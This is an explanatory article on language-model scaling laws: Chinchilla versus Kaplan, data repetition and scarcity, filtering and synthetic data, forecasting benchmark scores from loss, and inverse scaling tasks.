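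The usual reply is that small falls in loss can matter greatly. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 3% below Gopher's, but its scores were much higher:

| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension from high school exams | 71.6% | 82.3% |

One reason is that the 3% figure includes the irreducible loss. Chinchilla's improvement on the reducible part alone is 19%. Another is that a model can improve greatly on a few important tokens while its average loss barely changes, as in the earlier example of a model that learns to add.

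These two positions are compatible, because Ord's point is about how much compute it takes to lower the loss, while the reply is about how much a lower loss is worth. The scaling law doesn't measure that worth, so it can't show whether scaling is a good investment. The multiples also count arithmetic operations rather than dollars, and cheaper chips or more efficient training methods make each step less expensive. Ord's argument does imply, however, that loss can fall at a steady rate only if compute grows exponentially or better methods make up the difference.

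### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 advice from Kaplan and colleagues partly to their learning rate schedule. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model, and developers normally lower it gradually until the end of training, which improves the final result. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, designed for a run of about 130 billion tokens. Partway through that schedule, the learning rate is still high, so a model's loss is higher than if the schedule had been planned to end there. They treated these intermediate losses as the results of shorter runs, which made short runs look worse than they were. The error was largest at small compute budgets, which allow only short runs, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the schedule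 made little difference, but they checked this only for models trained nearly to convergence, and they advised stopping long before that.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the two recommendations against each other. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the recommended model size was 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 law and 2.9 billion under theirs. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

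Porian and colleagues later found further causes of the disagreement. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), these were how the two teams counted parameters, how long they took to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether they tuned their settings separately for each model size. All these choices matter most in small models, as Pearce and Song (2024) pointed out in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann and colleagues' had more than 500 million.

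The way parameters are counted can greatly change the measured size of a small model. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. One of their small models, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 390,000 parameters by their formula, but its embedding table would have added another 6.4 million. In a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table adds only 5%. Between these two models, size grows 3,750-fold by their count but only about 230-fold with the embeddings included. A law fitted mainly to small models using their count will therefore exaggerate how quickly the best model size should grow with compute.

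The correction changed how developers divide their budgets, but few now follow the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter exactly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it costs less to run. K2-Horizon's flagship, for example, was trained on about 640 tokens per active parameter in its first stage, or about 40 when inactive parameters are included.

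Loss also changes little near the best split of compute between model size and data, so a developer can miss that split by a factor of two with little effect. Under the published constants, the supposedly ideal model, with 32 billion parameters, has a loss of 1.930, compared with 1.937 for Chinchilla, which is more than twice the size.

### Why small experiments can miss the law

A survey by Li and colleagues found that scaling laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues concluded that the scaling law does hold in tiny models, but only after far more tuning than researchers normally do.

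They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. At each size, they tried many configurations, meaning random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and kept the best result. The number of configurations made a dramatic difference:

| Configurations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too much noise to fit a law reliably |
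| 64 | A clear law, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding at least one such configuration for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. A researcher who tunes both lightly will probably underestimate the small model's best performance, and so overestimate the benefit of scale.

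Other choices mattered less. The researchers tried six ways of counting parameters, and all six gave reasonable laws. This seems to conflict with the idea that counting explains much of the earlier dispute, but they were testing how well the laws predicted loss, not how they divided a compute budget. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%, but the researchers could see a rough law without it.

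Small models can be tuned extensively because each training run takes little compute. If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows as the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as more than 60,000 runs with 4 million.

### Why would loss follow a power law?

In the best-known theory, the way prediction error falls with scale depends on the shape of the data. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed the theory, and Bahri, Dyer and colleagues developed it further in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). Text or images can be described with a huge number of variables, but those variables are not independent, so the data may vary in only d directions, much as a winding road through a three-dimensional landscape has only one.

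Suppose a network with N parameters divides this d-dimensional space into about N regions and makes a straight-line approximation within each. The width of each region then shrinks as N^(−1/d). For a smooth function, the approximation error grows as the square of that width, and the loss grows roughly as the square of the error. The reducible loss therefore falls roughly as N^(−4/d).

Doubling the parameters would cut the reducible loss sixteenfold in one dimension but by only about 21% in twelve, because there is much more space to fill. A similar argument applies to data, since D examples scattered through a d-dimensional space are about D^(−1/d) apart.

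The theory explains why progress is regular and slow. Lourie and colleagues note that it also implies the exponents for parameters and data should be equal. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are equal within their margins of error, though the originally published ones, 0.34 and 0.28, looked like evidence against equality.

The dimension d is hard to determine. An exponent of 0.348 implies a d between 11 and 12, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076, from a formula with no irreducible loss, implies about 53. Unless researchers measure d independently, almost any exponent would fit the theory. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) adds that theories of this type explain the power law but not the level at which error stops falling.

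Liu offers a rival explanation in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*. It attributes part of the loss to interference between features, because the model must represent many more of them than its width allows. This part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so this part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3). That is also close to the measured exponent, so the exponent alone isn't enough to choose between the theories.

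### How far to trust an extrapolated curve

An extrapolated curve is most reliable a short distance beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues' law held for a model eight times as large as any they had used to fit it. When they fitted the law to several separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss.

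Assumptions about irreducible loss can change which network design to choose. The researchers compared two versions of a network that differed in where they placed the layers that keep its internal numbers in a stable range. One version was better at every size near those tested. The other would eventually overtake it if each version had its own irreducible loss, but not if both had the same one. The small experiments couldn't settle which assumption was right.

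A formula that closely fits existing training runs may still forecast others poorly. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on a large set of training runs. The formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the runs used to fit it, but its error was about three times as large far outside the range of those runs as within it. Hoffmann and colleagues found in their own results that the line relating compute to the best model size curved slightly, so small models gave a different forecast from large ones. They thought they might still be overestimating the best size.

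Any forecast also assumes that training conditions stay the same. The constants depend on the tokenizer and the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to runs that used less than one full pass through the data, so their law doesn't cover cases where a developer runs out of new text and has to repeat it. Within those limits, a company can use well-tuned small runs to estimate the loss of a somewhat larger model and be fairly confident that the loss will be lower.

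A developer can predict a model's loss more confidently than any particular skill. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their losses are equal, but a developer who knows the loss in advance still doesn't know what those abilities will be. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee improvement on every task. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%.

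## What happens when training data run short or improve in quality?

The Chinchilla law treats every training token as new, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that didn't repeat any text. If a developer trains a model ten times on the same 100 billion tokens, the formula predicts the same loss as for a trillion different tokens. That prediction is too low, because a model learns less from a page the second time.

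### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, compared training on repeated text with training on new text, using more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. Some runs lasted as many as 1,500 epochs, or full passes over the same text. The first few repetitions were almost as useful as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

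Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repetition of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the repetitions gives, to a good approximation, the effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of epochs. The constant R* sets how fast repeated text loses its value, and the fitted figure was 15.4. With 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives:

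| Epochs | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens | Worth of one more epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 97 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 80 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 37 billion |
| 64 | 6.4 trillion | 1.61 trillion | 2 billion |

However long training continues, the effective data, D′, can't exceed 1.64 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla law explained 78% of the variation in loss across 182 runs when it used D′ in place of the total token count, D, and discounted the parameters of oversized models in a similar way. The original law, which counts repeated tokens as new, explained 14%.

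### When repetition does harm

Training for too many epochs can make a model worse at predicting new text, because it may start to memorise its training text. This is called overfitting. The formula doesn't account for it. In the formula, extra epochs eventually stop helping but never make the model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left runs that overfitted out of their fit.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm into the law. They counted every processed token in full and added a penalty, which in its simplest form is

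P × R × N / U

where P is a fitted constant. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty, and so does halving the unique data. The change matters for how developers spend compute. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into more epochs, while the penalty favours larger models and fewer epochs once the budget is big enough. Lovelace and colleagues tested the advice by training the model that each law favoured, with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The older law's choice, 950 million parameters and seven epochs, reached a perplexity of 19.3. Theirs, 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, reached 17.7. The models were small, but a law that picks the better model before anyone trains it has passed a harder test than fitting old results.

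Four epochs is therefore a rule of thumb with exceptions. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan et al., 2026) shows that the number of times data can be repeated with little harm to the model depends on the data's size and distribution. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit sooner than conventional ones. Repeating only part of a dataset can also be worse than repeating all of it. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times significantly damaged the model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, by Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, found the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats.

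### Fixed text and unlimited compute

If text is scarcer than compute, it may be worth using compute very inefficiently to learn more from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

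The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling each parameter slightly towards zero at every training step. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With weight decay tuned this way, loss fell steadily as models grew. Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text, with different random starting points and data orders, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss than they expected from a single model of any size.

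| Method | Lowest loss | Data that ordinary training would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, tuned | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 (extrapolated) | 460 million |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size and number of models | 3.17 (extrapolated) | 1 billion |

The last figure, a 5.17-fold gain, is an extrapolation based on another extrapolation. The best ensemble trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times the data. An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, but a single small model trained partly on text from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement. The gains were similar up to 1.6 billion tokens, the largest amount tested. K2-Horizon's first training stage used over 9,000 times as much, so these results don't establish that the largest developers would see a fivefold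 gain.

Later work supports the main finding. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token while some earlier tokens are hidden. They estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

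*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, get more out of repeated text than ordinary models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. Strong weight decay lowered these losses to 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the advantage had come from comparing poorly tuned models.

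### How much text is left?

Some developers are already short of text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that 100 million tokens is a realistic limit for Basque or Slovenian. The best-known estimates for the whole web come from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI study whose revised version has figures for 2024. It starts from about 250 billion pages in Google's index, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion.

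| Source | Tokens, in trillions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages indexed by search engines | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Much of this text is low quality, and Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. They then multiplied that amount by three to five, because developers can train on the same text more than once. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Will we run out of data*, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

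When Villalobos and colleagues made their forecast, the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion in a little under four years. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers will be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. At this rate of growth, a tenfold error in the stock estimate would move the date by only 2.6 years, but the date also depends on developers continuing the trend. K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens are about 7% of the estimated stock.

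Reaching the limit wouldn't stop progress, but the supply of new text would no longer keep up with compute. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples each year. If parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute, developers would need twice as many tokens every year.

These totals also depend on which data count as usable. *InfoLaw* (2026) began with 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-duplicates. DCLM-Baseline, a popular public dataset, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl.

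### Does better text beat more text?

Such severe filtering can be worthwhile. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, an article on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss would not have been a fair measure for models trained on different text.

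At the largest budget, six years of better data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of better recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, since adding a data effect to a recipe effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

The experiment used about a 30,000th of GPT-3's training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even the 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion, so the experiment probably measured the benefit of selecting better text and provides little evidence about the benefit of having more of it. Patel and Han point out that selection may also matter most for small models, which have little capacity to spare. They add that much research on model design has aimed to make huge training runs possible by keeping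 them stable and within memory limits, which does not benefit a tiny run. The benchmarks might also favour data improvements, since the makers of recent datasets choose text partly by whether it improves models' performance. The 12-fold figure is therefore good evidence that data quality matters greatly in small models, but weak evidence about how much of the progress in the largest models it explains.

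*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) provides direct evidence that filtering training data helps less as models get larger. The researchers trained models on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same sample. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text with enough training. Adding documents with their words in random order even lowered the final loss of the 330-million-parameter model. The researchers' explanation is that a large model can keep what it learns from bad text separate from what it learns from good text. They don't expect this to work for plausible falsehoods.

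Developers still have reason to filter now. Mohri and colleagues calculate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of one Common Crawl collection would outperform training on a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. They extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. For now, the best choice is probably a moderate filter with some repetition. In the experiments in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, this was probably better than using all the unfiltered text once, which was better than repeating strictly filtered text.

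### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write new training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each of 164,000 web documents as an encyclopaedia article, up to 32 times. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the rewrites and the originals together. Its loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to using 1.48 times as much real data, but the gain had levelled off by 32 versions. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated reasoning to connect them was equivalent to using 1.80 times as much real data.

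Llama had learned from far more than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so the rewritten text may have contained some of that extra knowledge. A frontier developer would have no better-informed model to use in this way. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole gain, but they did not test it by training a generator from scratch. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem in a 2025 study. They trained a model on 200 million tokens, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on the real and generated text together. The new model was clearly better than the old one, although no outside information had been added. One theory is that this method implicitly combines the two models, as an ensemble does. That would fit the 2026 finding that training on self-generated text does not improve an ordinary ensemble, whereas training on rewritten text does.

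Training on model output can also make models worse, which researchers call model collapse. It can happen when rare material is lost. If a phrase makes up one in a million of the phrases that a model produces, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in a sample of a million. A new model trained only on a sample without the phrase would be unlikely to pass it on to the next. Over many generations, the text would become less varied. Keeping the original text in the mixture prevents this, and Kim and colleagues credited the mixture for avoiding collapse in 2025, but they tested only one round. Developers have less control over the web, where the share of generated text is rising, and Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether that will do harm.

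### One name for several inputs

"More data" can therefore mean fresh text, another epoch, a better selection or generated text, and there is no fixed rule for how much of one equals a given amount of another. In the Chinchilla law, a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for every size of model. But when Xu and colleagues trained on repeated data, extra unique text helped large models more than small ones. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models on 23 datasets to study how removing duplicates, filtering and rewriting alter the scaling law.

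Fresh text of a consistent kind is the dependable input, the one for which standard forecasts work. Other inputs can help a great deal, but each helps only up to a limit, which a forecast from small runs can miss. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes how this happens. If a developer has a billion tokens of excellent mathematics and makes them a tenth of the training mixture, a trial run of 10 billion tokens goes through the mathematics once, while a full run of a trillion tokens with the same recipe goes through it 100 times.

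## Can a model's test scores be predicted before it is trained?

A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run wants to know how well the model will write programs or answer science questions, but the scaling laws described so far predict only its loss. The usual solution is to predict the loss and then estimate the test score of a model with that loss.

Predicting loss first, then accuracy from loss, helps because accuracy is hard to extrapolate directly. It stays near chance while models are too weak for the task, then climbs, then flattens as it approaches 100%. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted accuracy directly from model size and the amount of training data, with an average error of more than 30 percentage points. When they predicted loss first, the average error was about 4 points.

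### From compute to loss to score

Bhagia and colleagues wanted to predict the scores of two models from OLMo 2, a family of open language models. One had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. To do this, they trained 16 small models with the same design and data mixture. They used four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained a separate model of each size at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter.

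They then measured each model's task loss on each benchmark, meaning how badly it predicted the text of the correct answers. Each HellaSwag question, for instance, describes an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a reluctant dog, and offers four possible next sentences. The task loss is the model's total loss on the right sentence, divided by the sentence's length in bytes. The model's answer is the sentence with the lowest loss.

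For the step from compute to loss, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to the task loss, with separate constants for each benchmark. For the step from loss to accuracy, they fitted an S-shaped curve to about 1,400 measurements, most of them from saved copies of the small models partway through training:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the task loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, a + b is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness. (With the formula written this way, k is negative, because accuracy rises as loss falls.) Take an invented benchmark with four options per question, so that b is 0.25 and a is 0.75, and let L₀ be 1 and k be −6:

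| Task loss | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 31% | |
| 1.2 | 42% | 11 points |
| 1.0 | 63% | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 83% | 20 points |
| 0.6 | 94% | 11 points |

Equal falls in loss produce unequal gains in accuracy, so an error in the forecast loss distorts predicted accuracy more in the middle of the range. If the true loss is 1.0 and the forecast is 1.05, the predicted accuracy is nearly 6 points too low. With the same error at a loss of 0.6, it is less than 2 points too low.

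The 16 small models together used less than 1% of the compute of the two large ones, and the larger of those two used about 200 times as much as the biggest small model. The table shows each forecast's error for the 13-billion-parameter model as a percentage of the model's actual accuracy.

| Benchmark | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 0.7% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1.1% |
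| HellaSwag | Everyday scenes | 2.5% |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 7.8% |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 11.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 17.5% |

On both ARC benchmarks, the forecast task loss was too high, which made the forecast accuracy too low. Replacing the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text cut the ARC-Challenge forecast error for the 7-billion-parameter model from 16.9% to 1.4%. But on MMLU, the same change raised the error for the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.7% to 5.0%. A forecaster has to choose one kind of loss before the large model exists, so judging the method by its best result on each benchmark overstates how reliable it would be in use.

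### What developers predicted about their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts across a much wider gap. One predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data, using smaller models trained with between a 1,000th and a 10,000th of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

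The other forecast concerned HumanEval, the set of programming problems that OpenAI had introduced with Codex. OpenAI found that an unusual measure of success followed a power law in compute, C:

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that are correct. Suppose that the negative natural log of the pass rate, averaged over problems, starts at 4 and halves with each large increase in compute, to 2, 1 and 0.5. A typical pass rate (strictly, the geometric mean) would then rise from 2% to 14%, 37% and 61%. An ordinary chart of pass rates would show models going from nearly useless to fairly good, although one simple formula covers the whole range.

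OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before training finished. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

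This was a real forecast, but it covered only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because OpenAI could not otherwise estimate the pass rate. It therefore excluded problems that small models could almost never solve, which are the ones where a new ability would show up. Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret.

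Meta tried the two-step method on Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in pretraining. According to Bhagia and colleagues, who took their S-shaped curve from Meta, the company predicted accuracy on only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge. Large models score close to the maximum on that benchmark, which leaves little room for an unexpected result. After post-training, the Llama 3 models scored 83.4% with 8 billion parameters, 94.8% with 70 billion and 96.9% with 405 billion.

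Forecasts are probably more useful to developers for choosing training data. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the team trained several small models on a candidate mixture of text, used them to predict how a large model would perform with it, and repeated the process for other mixtures. The team then trained a larger model on the chosen mixture and tested it on important benchmarks. A forecast only has to rank the mixtures correctly to be useful here, and testing the larger model can show whether it did.

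A model's average score over many tasks is easier to predict than its score on any one task, since errors on separate tasks partly cancel. Gadre and colleagues predicted such an average in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). Bhagia and colleagues estimate that their forecast took 5% or more of the compute used to train the large model.

### Forecasts from models that already exist

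A forecaster can also make predictions without training any models, by using the scores that many developers have released for models of different sizes. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying numbers can summarise most of a model's results. Ruan and colleagues (2024) inferred such numbers and used them instead of scale to predict performance.

The forecaster estimates how the hidden variables rise with compute within each family of models, and how the score on the test of interest depends on those variables across all the families. For a planned model, the forecaster uses its family and compute budget to estimate the hidden variables, then uses those to predict the score. This costs almost nothing because other people have already paid for the training runs.

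The drawback is that model families differ in more than compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, compared five public families and found that one, INCITE, deviated slightly from the others. They suspect that its training data contained benchmark questions. A regression can't separate this advantage from skill unless someone has checked the training data, and many developers don't publish theirs.

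### How many tasks scale smoothly?

The picture looks less tidy when researchers examine tasks one at a time. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used. For each one, they looked at whether the scores followed a simple curve of the form

y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is the score and x measures how well the model predicts a fixed sample of text. When this formula holds, plotting y against e^(cx) gives a straight line, which a forecaster can extend.

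Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved in this smooth and predictable way. On some of the others, larger models did worse, or scores changed direction partway. Some tasks improved too erratically to extrapolate, and some showed no visible trend. On the rest, which the researchers call breakthrough tasks, scores stayed low and then rose steeply. The tasks were established tests from well-known collections, so the exceptions were easy to find.

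The 39% figure doesn't measure how often score forecasts succeed in general, though. A breakthrough task may follow an S-shaped curve, which the two-step method can fit if some of the small models have reached the rising part. And sometimes a trend is missing because the experiment was too narrow. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, one group of models showed no trend, but another group, which covered a wider range of losses, did.

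The text used to measure loss can also change the result. Researchers comparing models trained on different data have to measure loss on a common sample. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two collections of web text and other material. On HellaSwag, both groups of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on text from C4. When loss was measured on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, which tests reading comprehension through conversation, the same change of sample reversed the ranking, from RedPajama models looking better to C4 models looking better.

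Changing the experimental set-up had similar effects. The researchers compared the models of Gadre and colleagues with 200 checkpoints from a different project, all measured on C4. Of the ten tasks that both projects had used, three showed clearly different trends. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other. The projects had given the models different numbers of answer options, and the models also differed in design. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a published trend for a benchmark applies to her own version of it.

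### Probability on the wrong answers

Schaeffer and colleagues found that one reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict is that they depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Scaling laws for the right answer don't predict the probabilities of the wrong ones.

The table shows an invented question with four options. The probabilities are small because the model also puts probability on all the other text it might write.

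| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Probability of wrong answer A | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of wrong answer B | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Probability of wrong answer C | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 40% | 40% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model assigns twice as much probability to the correct answer, so its loss on that answer falls from 3.2 to 2.5. But it also assigns much more probability to one of the wrong answers, and it gets the question wrong.

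To see how often this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the five public model families on a dozen benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the result was the log probability of the correct answer. That fell to 40% when the result was the correct answer's share of the probability on the available options, and it was lower still for accuracy. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

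Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability from one wrong answer to another need not cancel out over a long test. Such a shift changes the score only when one of the wrong answers is close to overtaking the correct one, and nothing guarantees an equal and opposite change on another question. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with the Brier score, which accounts for the probability the model gave every option, does not help much. A better forecast might have to predict the probability of each wrong answer to each question. The researchers found some hope for this, because probability on right and wrong answers usually rises together as compute grows. But for any given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

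Bhagia and colleagues' accurate MMLU forecasts are therefore surprising, because they used a task loss that ignores wrong answers. Their models all had the same design and data mixture, so probability may have shifted among the wrong answers in a similar way as the models grew, and the S-shaped curve would have accounted for the typical shift. They also tried a loss that included the wrong answers. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this reduced the forecast error on OpenBookQA from 7.8% to 0.2% but raised it on MMLU from 0.7% to 20.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues have probably identified a real cause of the difficulty, but including the wrong answers in this simple way does not remove it.

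### Tasks on which larger models do worse

On some tasks, a forecast based on small models gets the direction of change wrong. *Inverse Scaling* describes the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran to find such tasks, with up to $100,000 for the best entry. Entrants developed their tasks on GPT-3 models, and the organisers then tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the pattern wasn't specific to one company's models. The models' training compute ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP.

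The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, all of the lowest grade. People found the winning tasks easy. Their answers agreed with the official ones at least 98% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why larger models did worse:

| Suggested cause | Example | Mistake that larger models made more often |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | End a famous saying with an unusual word | Completing the saying in the normal way |
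| The model imitates errors in its training text | Judge a valid argument of the form "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Rejecting the argument, as people often do |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Say which of two things a beagle is not | Choosing "dog" |
| Correct examples suggest the wrong rule | Judge whether a bet was sensible, given the odds | Judging the bet by whether it paid off |

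In each case, the larger models failed because they had become better at something else, such as recalling sayings or detecting patterns. The beagle question shows how this might happen in stages. A very small model can't follow the format, so it guesses. A larger one can identify a beagle as a dog but doesn't account for the word "not", so it scores below chance. An even larger model might account for the "not" and answer correctly.

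Several trends did reverse. Jason Wei and colleagues tested the prize tasks on Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters and used up to 25 times as much compute as the largest models in the contest, and reported that performance began to improve again on seven of the eleven tasks. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious, because on three of those seven the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. On the betting task, which they call Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. GPT-4 also did very well on the logical argument task, but the correct answer to every question in that task was "Yes", so a change in a model's bias toward that word could account for much of the swing in scores.

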